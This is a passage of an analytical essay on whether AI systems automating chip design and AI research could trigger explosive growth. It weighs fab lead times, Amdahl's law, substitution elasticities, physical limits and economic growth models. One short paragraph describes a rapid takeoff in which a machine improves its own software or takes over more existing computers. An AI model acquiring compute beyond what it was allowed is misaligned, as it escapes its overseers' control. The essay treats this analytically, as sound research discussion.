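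Another industry estimate from the 1990s helps to put an upper limit on the effect. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, found that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by about 58 per cent a year, while the number that an engineer could design was growing by 21 per cent. If better chips had caused all the growth in engineers' productivity, its elasticity with respect to chip performance would be about 0.4. A hundredfold improvement in computers would then make each designer only about seven times as productive. Even this overstates the hardware's contribution, since people wrote the software. The estimate also covers only design, not the development of new manufacturing processes, which supplied most of the extra transistors.

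So Moore's law was recursive in a weak sense. The historical trend, and therefore the value of 0.8 for φ, already includes whatever help engineers got from earlier chips. With machine designers, chips would also help by increasing research effort itself.

### AI systems that design chips

By 2026 AI systems had taken over some tasks that used to need an engineer's judgement. The longest-running example is AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It arranges the large blocks of a chip, mainly memory. A neural network places the blocks one at a time, conventional software fills in the small components, and the program receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. It learns which placements work well by repeating this over many layouts. The team reported that in under six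 hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took Google's engineers months.

Google has used the method in several generations of its AI chips. It reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one 2023 chip with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' version, and 25 blocks of Trillium, announced in 2024, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter. People still decided what the chips should do, designed their logic and checked the results.

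Outsiders have not confirmed the advantage. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs, where an older optimisation technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the test had used much less computing power and had left out the training on earlier chips that the method depends on. Google's chip designs are secret, so nobody outside can repeat the original comparison. Google still uses AlphaChip, which suggests that its engineers find the method worthwhile, but reducing the wiring by a few per cent improves a chip only slightly.

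Other groups have tried to automate the design of whole processors. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences generated the logic of a simple processor in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The manufactured chip ran Linux at roughly the speed of an Intel 486 from 1991. People had chosen the instruction set and prepared the examples.

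In *Design Conductor* (2026), the start-up Verkor reported that an AI agent had turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished layout for a small processor in 12 hours. The company checked the design by simulation, using a design kit meant for teaching and research, so there was no physical chip to test. By Verkor's comparison, the processor would be about as fast as a budget laptop chip from around 2010. Both projects drew on decades of published knowledge about how to build processors. They show that machines can carry out a long design task quickly, but neither advanced the state of the art in chips.

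AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, comes closer to having AI improve the chips that AI runs on. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its changes removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still gave correct answers. However, the conventional software used later in the design process also found the same saving independently.

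AlphaEvolve had a clearer success with kernels, the short programs that tell a chip how to carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. It found a better way to divide up the work, which made the kernels used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 per cent. Google's engineers chose the problem and wrote the test, and the company measured the result itself. An AI system therefore sped up the training of its own successors, but a 1 per cent saving is like the coupon on Yudkowsky's single bond unless the models trained in the time saved find further savings at least as large.

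## What faster thinking cannot speed up

Google could use AlphaEvolve's faster kernels as soon as its engineers had tested them, because a kernel is software, but it could not use the simplified arithmetic circuit until a factory had made the chip. The calculations of how much design effort a feedback loop needs ignore this delay, because they assume that laboratories and factories keep up with the designers. If they do not, the result depends on how much of the time between chip generations is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting.

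### From research to volume output

Each hardware generation requires a new manufacturing process, called a node, and new chips designed for it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that developing a node, building the capacity for it and raising output to high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". TSMC's next major node, A14, should enter risk production (small runs on ordinary production lines to find faults) in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

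*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides making a chip into thirteen steps. Engineers first write code that describes what each part of the circuit does in every clock cycle. They check the code, convert it into a layout of transistors and wires, and send the layout to the factory. Checking can take 70 per cent of the effort, and a full round of tests on a complex chip can use thousands of processor-hours. The factory then makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto silicon, and the wafers take three to four months to go through thousands of processing steps. The first version rarely goes on sale, and each correction usually needs new masks and adds months to the schedule.

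A new node also needs factory space. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2025 that a large factory costs more than $20 billion, with $4–6 billion going to the building and most of the rest to equipment. Its figures come from Exyte, a company that has helped build nearly 300 such plants. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, estimates that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

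| Step | Calendar time | Cost | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the manufacturing process | several years | billions of dollars | thinking, alternating with test wafers |
| Designing and checking a chip | one year to several | hundreds of millions of dollars | mostly thinking, with long computer simulations |
| Making the first wafers, and again after each correction | 3–4 months | tens of millions of dollars per mask set | waiting |
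| Building a factory, from permits to first wafers | about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe, 38 in the US | over $20 billion with equipment | mostly waiting |
| Getting the most advanced printing machines | 18–24 months from order | included above | waiting |
| Raising output | 1–2 years | | finding faults is thinking, testing each remedy is waiting |

These steps overlap. TSMC builds factories while it is still developing the process, and it works on several nodes at once. N2 and A14 can therefore reach volume production about three years apart even though each takes five to seven years. Machine designers could start more generations in parallel, but only if the later ones did not need lessons from the earlier ones. A designer that runs on chips also gains nothing from a better chip until that chip can be bought, so a long lead time delays the feedback loop even when new generations arrive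 often.

### How waiting limits the gain

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to any process with steps that cannot be hurried. Let the whole process take one unit of time, let w be the share that nobody can shorten, and suppose that everything else goes s times as fast. Then

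new time = w + (1 − w)/s

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

As s grows, the second term in the new time shrinks towards zero, but w stays the same. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up therefore approaches 1/w and can never exceed it.

Suppose that a year's progress in chips consists of eleven months of thinking and one month of waiting. Designers who think twice as fast finish in 6.5 months. At ten times the speed they need 2.1 months, and at a hundred times the speed they need 1.1 months. If thinking took no time, the month of waiting would remain and progress would be 12 times as fast. That would still be a large change, since chips that used to double in performance every two years would double every two months.

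Waiting also changes the shape of the curve. In Yudkowsky's halving series, infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Suppose instead that 1.5 of the first 18 months are spent waiting, and that every later doubling needs the same wait. Only the other 16.5 months halve with each doubling, so the thinking never adds up to more than 33 months, and n doublings take just under 33 + 1.5n months. A thousandfold improvement then takes about four years instead of three, and a millionfold improvement takes about five and a quarter. Human designers would have needed 15 and 30 years. Growth no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, but approaches an exponential with a doubling time of 1.5 months.

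Assuming that only one month in twelve is fixed is generous for a whole node. If a generation takes six years, and the only fixed parts are 20 months to build a factory in Taiwan and four months to make the first wafers, then w, the share of the time that faster thinking cannot shorten, is a third, and the speed-up cannot exceed 3. At the American pace of construction, the maximum is 1.7. Both limits are too low to the extent that construction overlaps with research. They may be too high because the research itself includes many rounds of test wafers, which also take fixed time. For a new chip made with an existing process in an existing factory, the fixed part might be a single four-month pass through the factory in a three-year project, which would allow a ninefold speed-up.

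### Shortening the slowest step

Designers who had to wait would presumably try to do something about it. Yudkowsky makes this point by contrasting a rational agent with a uranium pile. The pile does nothing to remove a control rod that someone pushes into it, whereas a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle and puts its resources where they achieve the most. Once thinking takes few resources, designers would likely gain the most by shortening the waits.

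Some of the waits can be shortened. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, claims that it can process 2-nanometre wafers in 50 days instead of the usual 120 by handling them one at a time at every step, and urgent orders in 15 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). If the fixed month in twelve shrank eightfold, as the urgent orders would, the maximum speed-up would rise from 12 times to 96 times. But Rapidus had not begun mass production when it made the claim, and urgent wafers are usually fast partly because they go ahead of others.

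Construction times vary for reasons that have little to do with physics. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slower American pace to permits and to crews not building around the clock. Exyte's technology chief also credits the experience of Taiwanese builders, who work from drawings with half the detail. He recommends testing a complete digital model of a factory before construction starts, so that thinking could replace some of the waiting. On the design side, a personal blog post, *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, draws on experience rather than measurements to call a reduction to a third of today's timeline credible, because problems that used to take weeks now often take days.

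But after each saving, another step becomes the slowest, and it may be slow too. The most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. A chipmaker that orders one waits 18 to 24 months and then has to install and qualify it, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* (Intel is a client of the firm). A factory built in ten months would stand empty for most of a year unless its owner had ordered the machines in advance. To deliver sooner, ASML would have to expand, and so would its suppliers of lenses and lasers, which have lead times of their own. The firms and specialised crews that build chip factories also build data centres, so demand for AI makes the factories profitable but also takes away people who could build them.

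Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about timing. With enough time, able designers could probably shorten most of these waits, perhaps with robots and simpler manufacturing methods. But they would have to make the first improvements using today's factories and suppliers, so the early rounds of any hardware acceleration would have lead times close to today's, even if later rounds were faster.

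Yudkowsky's preferred way around this problem is a rapid takeoff in which a machine first improves its own software or gains access to more existing computers. It can reinvest those gains quickly, without waiting for factories to make new chips. Whether this works depends on whether software research has its own bottlenecks.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a process as something that thinking cannot replace at all. Often it can be replaced in part. A chip designer who reasons more carefully might need three rounds of test wafers instead of five, and an AI researcher might choose experiments so well that fewer are necessary. Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

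F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more thinking can raise F without limit even if K never grows. When it is below 1, they are complements, and F has a ceiling if K stays fixed. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

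The table shows the effect of increasing thinking a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, assuming equal weights (γ = 0.5) and starting values of K = L = F = 1.

| σ | Effort after 100 times as much thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
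| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with w = γ. The row for 0.9 shows that the ceiling can be high. An economist would still classify the inputs as complements at that value, yet thinking alone could multiply effective research effort several hundredfold before the returns ran out.

### Thinking and experiments in AI research

AI laboratories use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ for this research. They assembled 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used to train models.

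They used prices to estimate how easily computing and labour can replace each other. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and it will shift further if the two are easy to substitute. If the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to pay, research computing per employee should rise by σ per cent. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

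They then tried a second version, in which the useful input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. The estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inputs would be almost perfect complements.

The two versions give different results because the largest models grew so fast. Imagine a laboratory that has the same staff as a few years ago and a thousand times the research computing, but whose largest model also takes a thousand times as much computing to train. Each researcher can use a thousand times as many operations, and because operations became much cheaper relative to salaries, the laboratory appears to have substituted computing for people. But each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and the price of one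 has risen much faster than pay. Because the laboratory keeps buying the same number despite the higher price, it appears unable to do without them.

The data are not enough to tell which version is right, especially as laboratories do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. If the first version were correct, allowing for the size of the training runs should not have changed the answer, but it did. In one check, calculating the price of computing differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which they call qualitatively similar even though the original estimate was above 1.

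The threshold for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1 and AI systems can do the research, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1 (equivalently, when the return to research, r, is above 1). If σ is below 1 and the supply of computing stays fixed, growth becomes explosive only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then have produced an explosion too. Even without explosive growth, the acceleration could be large if its ceiling were several hundredfold.

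Later models have not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and computing power (for experiments, training and running the AI researchers) as inputs that could run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within AI research as complements, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that computing power for experiments or training limits overall progress.

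Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a way around the bottleneck. Researchers often test an idea on a small model and predict how it would work on a large one. If those predictions are reliable at a thousandth of full size, the same budget covers a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage would not change their conclusion, but machines that kept getting better at such predictions could gradually loosen the bottleneck.

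### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments may miss the ideas that matter most. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They removed one innovation at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including a change of basic architecture, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scale they compared.

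They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their comparison, and to 352-fold when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also depends on scale for its benefit, contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain of about 3,360-fold that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

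On this reading, much of the apparent steady stream of new ideas was a couple of ideas that became more valuable as laboratories bought more hardware. The efficiency of a current type of transformer appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, as training runs grow about fourfold a year. Each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the measured gain by about 2.2 without any new invention. The same models show a constant twofold advantage when measured against a plain transformer.

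If hardware stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too. Valuable new ideas would also be harder to recognise, because an idea that helps at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A machine that improved its software to avoid waiting for new chips might therefore still need more chips for the best improvements.

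The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. The analysis also stops at 2023, so it omits systems trained to reason at length. By another estimate, that training gives a gain equivalent to ten times the training computation. A halt in chip production would not immediately cap the size of training runs, because the leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI chips and could buy or rent more.

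### How far physics allows chips to improve

A different objection is that chips must eventually reach a physical limit, whoever designs them. The best-known limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

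Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is a rough guess, the H100 uses about 120,000 times the physical minimum energy for erasing them, so its energy efficiency could double about 17 more times. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

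Present manufacturing methods will probably reach their limits much sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient chips made of conventional silicon transistors could become, allowing for energy lost in wires and through leakage. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, or between seven and eight doublings.

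Physical limits mean that an acceleration must eventually end, but they do not rule one out, and even the nearer limit leaves room for a great deal of it. With the rounded figures for chips, a 200-fold improvement takes 15 years at the old pace. If research effort grew in proportion to chip performance and nothing else held it back, the same improvement would take three and a half years, most of which would pass before chips were ten times better. A ceiling need not slow progress much until it is close. In the simplest model, the growth rate is multiplied by 1 − A/M, where A is the present level and M the maximum, so at a tenth of the maximum, growth is only 10 per cent slower than it would be without the limit.

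The more immediate worry is that the next improvements are already getting smaller. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20 per cent more onto a chip than N2, about three years later, and to use 25 to 30 per cent less energy at the same speed. The density gain is some 6 per cent a year, compared with an average of about 29 per cent a year between the 4004 and the H100 (26 per cent as a continuously compounded rate). Performance per dollar has lately grown much faster than these projected gains, through narrower number formats, better chip designs and tighter packaging. Those improvements depend more on design than on density, so machine designers could speed them up most readily.

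### What was in short supply in 2026

The most severe limit on computing in 2026 was the supply of memory, and computing was still far from its physical limits. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and sits next to the processor. Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its current generation, and expects the shortage to get worse that year and last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Its rival SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

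Memory production is slow to expand even though manufacturers have the money. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026), and Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was almost nine times that of a year earlier. But Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that a new $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not start work until 2030. Technical progress also adds to the shortage. Samsung's next types of HBM need larger chips with more layers of metal, so they take up more factory capacity, which the company is diverting from ordinary DRAM. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) raises the risk that the shortage will end in a glut, which may also make manufacturers wary of building too much.

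Electric power is another constraint with long lead times. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while its energy efficiency improves by, say, 40 per cent a year, its power demand will rise about 1.8-fold a year. Developers can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site, but factories still have to build the turbines and other generators.

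The supply of advanced processors depends heavily on TSMC. In October the company kept its 2026 budget for factories and equipment at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and more abroad. Its chief financial officer said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in these plans, but they still fall short of demand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says it will be a long time* reports that customers had booked all the output of TSMC's Arizona site through 2027. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that TSMC has moved volume production at its second Arizona factory up to the third quarter of 2027, and that another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028.

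Better designers could get more computing power from existing factories, because a customer that has booked wafers can use them for a better chip. A design that did twice as much work with the same silicon and memory would in effect double the computing power those factories produce. The first chips could arrive three to four months after the customer sent the layout to the factory, if the design worked the first time.

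## Economists' models of growth when research is automated

Chip factories, memory plants and power lines cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which the rest of the economy has to earn. The feedback loop between chips and their designers is therefore part of a larger one, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research and factories. Economists modeled this larger loop long before anyone automated research, with people doing the work that machines may soon do.

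### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas. The first is that anyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people should produce about twice as many inventions for everyone to share. The second, which Thomas Malthus argued, is that for most of history better technology did not make people richer for long, because populations grew until incomes fell back to subsistence.

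The second idea is that technology determines how many people can be supported. If land earns a third of all income, output per person falls by a third of a per cent for every one per cent rise in population. A one per cent improvement in technology then allows the population to grow by three per cent before incomes fall back to their original level. The extra people produce more inventions, which support still more people. In Kremer's simplest version, the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which makes growth hyperbolic.

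Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years and found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Rising seas also created something close to an experiment about 12,000 years ago, when they cut several regions off from one another and left the larger ones with room for more inventors. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The population of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

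This loop can make growth accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. A 1 per cent improvement in technology brings 3 per cent more people, who in the long run improve technology by a further 3r per cent, where r is the return to research. Growth therefore accelerates if r is more than a third. If research effort grew only in proportion to technology, r would have to be more than 1. The figure of 0.3 for the modern American economy would fall just short of even the lower threshold.

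Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had already drawn the hyperbola in 1960, in a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to about two dozen estimates of world population over two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero on the date in the paper's title, when the predicted population becomes infinite. The paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way.

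| Start of year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

World population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years after the paper came out. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and it fell below the rate the formula predicted in the late 1970s. A plot of population alone would have shown the break almost twenty years late.

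The loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer. The average has dropped from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two, and no shortage of food or land forced the decline. Demographers in 1960 already knew that births had fallen in the richest countries, so someone who modelled families' behaviour could have made a better forecast than a curve fitted to two thousand years of data.

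More researchers kept producing more ideas, so the failure does not count against that link. It also gives little reason to expect the same break with machines, because firms build machines when they expect a profit, and richer economies have so far built more of them. But it does show that hyperbolic growth can end far below any physical limit because people change what they do with the proceeds, and people would still decide how many machines to build.

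### Machines that substitute for workers

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), the model he referred Yudkowsky to, uses machines to make up for the workers missing because people have fewer children. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining workers more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, they compete with workers, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The workforce can then grow as quickly as the economy can pay for hardware, and economic growth becomes at least ten times as fast.

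A stripped-down calculation shows where the jump comes from. Suppose that computers earn 2 per cent of all income, other capital 33 per cent and human labour 65 per cent, and that these shares stay fixed. Let the computing power that a dollar buys grow by 35 per cent a year, the historical rate for transistors per chip. If people reinvest a constant share of output, output per person grows at

35% × (computers' share / labour's share) = 35% × 2/65 ≈ 1.1% a year.

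Labour's share is the denominator because labour is the only input that reinvestment cannot expand. If computers took over half of what workers do, the shares would be 34.5 and 32.5 per cent, and the same formula would give growth of 37 per cent a year.

This calculation leaves out research. In it, computers get cheaper at a fixed rate however large the economy becomes, which is why Hanson called his estimates conservative. But the calculation is optimistic in another respect, because its fixed shares imply that a cheap enough input can always make up for a scarce one.

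### Automating one task at a time

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why cheap inputs often fail to do this. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has soared, so concerts become steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

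Suppose that people want one haircut with every shirt, and that a haircut and a shirt each take an hour of work. If machines make shirts a hundred times faster, the pair takes 1.01 hours instead of 2, so output slightly less than doubles. This is Amdahl's law applied to an entire economy. The share of workers who cut hair rises from half to 99 per cent, shirts cost almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes on haircuts. Further growth then depends on how quickly barbers improve.

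In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model AI as the gradual automation of tasks. Production consists of many tasks that are complements, meaning their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. The effect on growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks and whether research is among them.

**Steady growth.** Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines are plentiful on the tasks they already do, output per person grows at x/(1 − σ), because the same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5 and x at 1 per cent, growth is a constant 2 per cent a year. The human share of tasks halves about every 70 years and never reaches zero. Automation can therefore continue for centuries without growth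 accelerating, which fits the record of the past 150 years.

If machines do every task in production, output is proportional to the number of machines, and no scarce input limits it. Suppose an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, has machines worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5 per cent of them to wear each year. Its stock of machines grows by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3 per cent a year. If technology then doubles what each machine produces, the growth rate rises to 11 per cent, and another doubling raises it to 27 per cent. When technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, growth keeps speeding up, but output is finite at every date.

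**Infinite output at a finite date.** For this, machines have to do research as well. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. If capital earns a share α of income, one per cent better technology ends up raising output by 1/(1 − α) per cent. Suppose machines carry a share f of the weight in research. In the version of the model where σ is 1, the formula reaches infinity when

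f × r / (1 − α) > 1.

If machines do all the research (f = 1), with capital earning a third of income and r at 0.3, as for the American economy, the left-hand side is 0.45 and the loop dies out. The left-hand side passes 1 only when capital's share of production exceeds 70 per cent. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed such models, reach a similar conclusion. Fully automating production raises the growth rate dramatically in nearly all of the models, while automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone.

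### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked in the national accounts for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. His tests depend on how spending on an input changes when its price falls. If the price of computing halves and σ is 2, people buy four times as much, so they spend twice as much on it. If σ is 0.5, they buy only 41 per cent more and spend 29 per cent less. An input that keeps getting cheaper eventually accounts for nearly all spending in the first case and very little in the second.

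An economy heading for an explosion should therefore show information technology taking a rising share of spending and investment, capital taking a rising share of income, and productivity and wages accelerating. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had slowed, and wages were not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that he estimated any crossing point was about a century away.

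His data predate AI systems that could do much research, so they are good evidence about how the economy used ordinary computers but weaker evidence about machines that replace the person using the computer. A loop that followed Moravec's equations might not have shown up in them yet.

### Several technologies at once

Chips, AI software and the rest of the economy's technology improve at different rates, and advances in each help the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models them as a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. The model also includes a feedback loop in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes in the model if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

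A matrix, or grid of numbers, records how technologies contribute to one another's progress, with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage by which the row's technology eventually improves when the column's technology improves by one per cent, counting only the direct effect.

A simple example includes only chips and AI software. It assumes that the research AI systems can do on a fixed budget equals chip performance per dollar multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either one doubles the AI research effort. It sets r at 5 for chips, from the industry's spending record, and at 0.83 for software, from the statistical fit to the Stockfish chess program. It also assumes that AI systems do all the software research but only 5 per cent of the chip research. One per cent more AI effort then improves software by 0.83 per cent and chips by 0.25 per cent (0.05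 × 5).

| | From 1% better chips | From 1% better software |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in chips | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Improvement in software | 0.83% | 0.83% |

If software improves by one per cent, AI does more research, which improves chips by 0.25 per cent and software by another 0.83 per cent, a total of 1.08. Those gains increase the research effort again, which adds 0.27 and 0.90 per cent, a total of 1.17. Each round of gains is 1.08 times as large as the one before, so the gains keep growing.

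The factor of 1.08 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of inputs while leaving their proportions unchanged. Whatever mix the process starts from, the mix with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, so growth accelerates only if that eigenvalue is above 1.

Because chips and software contribute to AI research in the same way here, the eigenvalue is simply the sum of each technology's r multiplied by the share of its research that AI does:

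| Share of chip research done by AI | Share of software research done by AI | Largest eigenvalue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.83 | fades |
| 10% | half | 0.92 | fades |
| 5% | all | 1.08 | accelerates |
| all | none | 5.00 | accelerates |
| all | all | 5.83 | accelerates |

With these figures, software research alone falls short of the threshold, but at 0.83 the successive rounds still multiply an outside improvement almost sixfold before they fade. Hardware research has an unusually high r, so automating a fifth of it is enough to reach the threshold without any help from software. For the same reason, when AI does all the software research, automating just 5 per cent of chip research is enough to cross the threshold.

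Adding the economic loop raises the eigenvalue further, from 1.08 to about 1.19. This assumes that AI also does 5 per cent of the work in ordinary production and in general research, for which r is 0.3, that other capital earns a third of income, and that spending on AI research grows in line with output.

The same pattern appears in a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which they call simple and calibrate to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

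That result combines uncertain quantities. If r for chips were 1.8, as the Stockfish correction would suggest, 5 per cent automation would add only 0.09, and the two-technology loop would fade at 0.92. If r for software were 1.2, software research could keep accelerating without any new chips. An eigenvalue also describes the loop at only one moment, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticities can change as technology advances, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop. The matrix also leaves out the time factories need to produce better chips.

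### The weak-link view

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies all these models, doubts that the explosion would come so quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks automating intelligence may well speed up economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links". According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he argues in the essay that the effect on total growth will look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades, even if AI advances rapidly.

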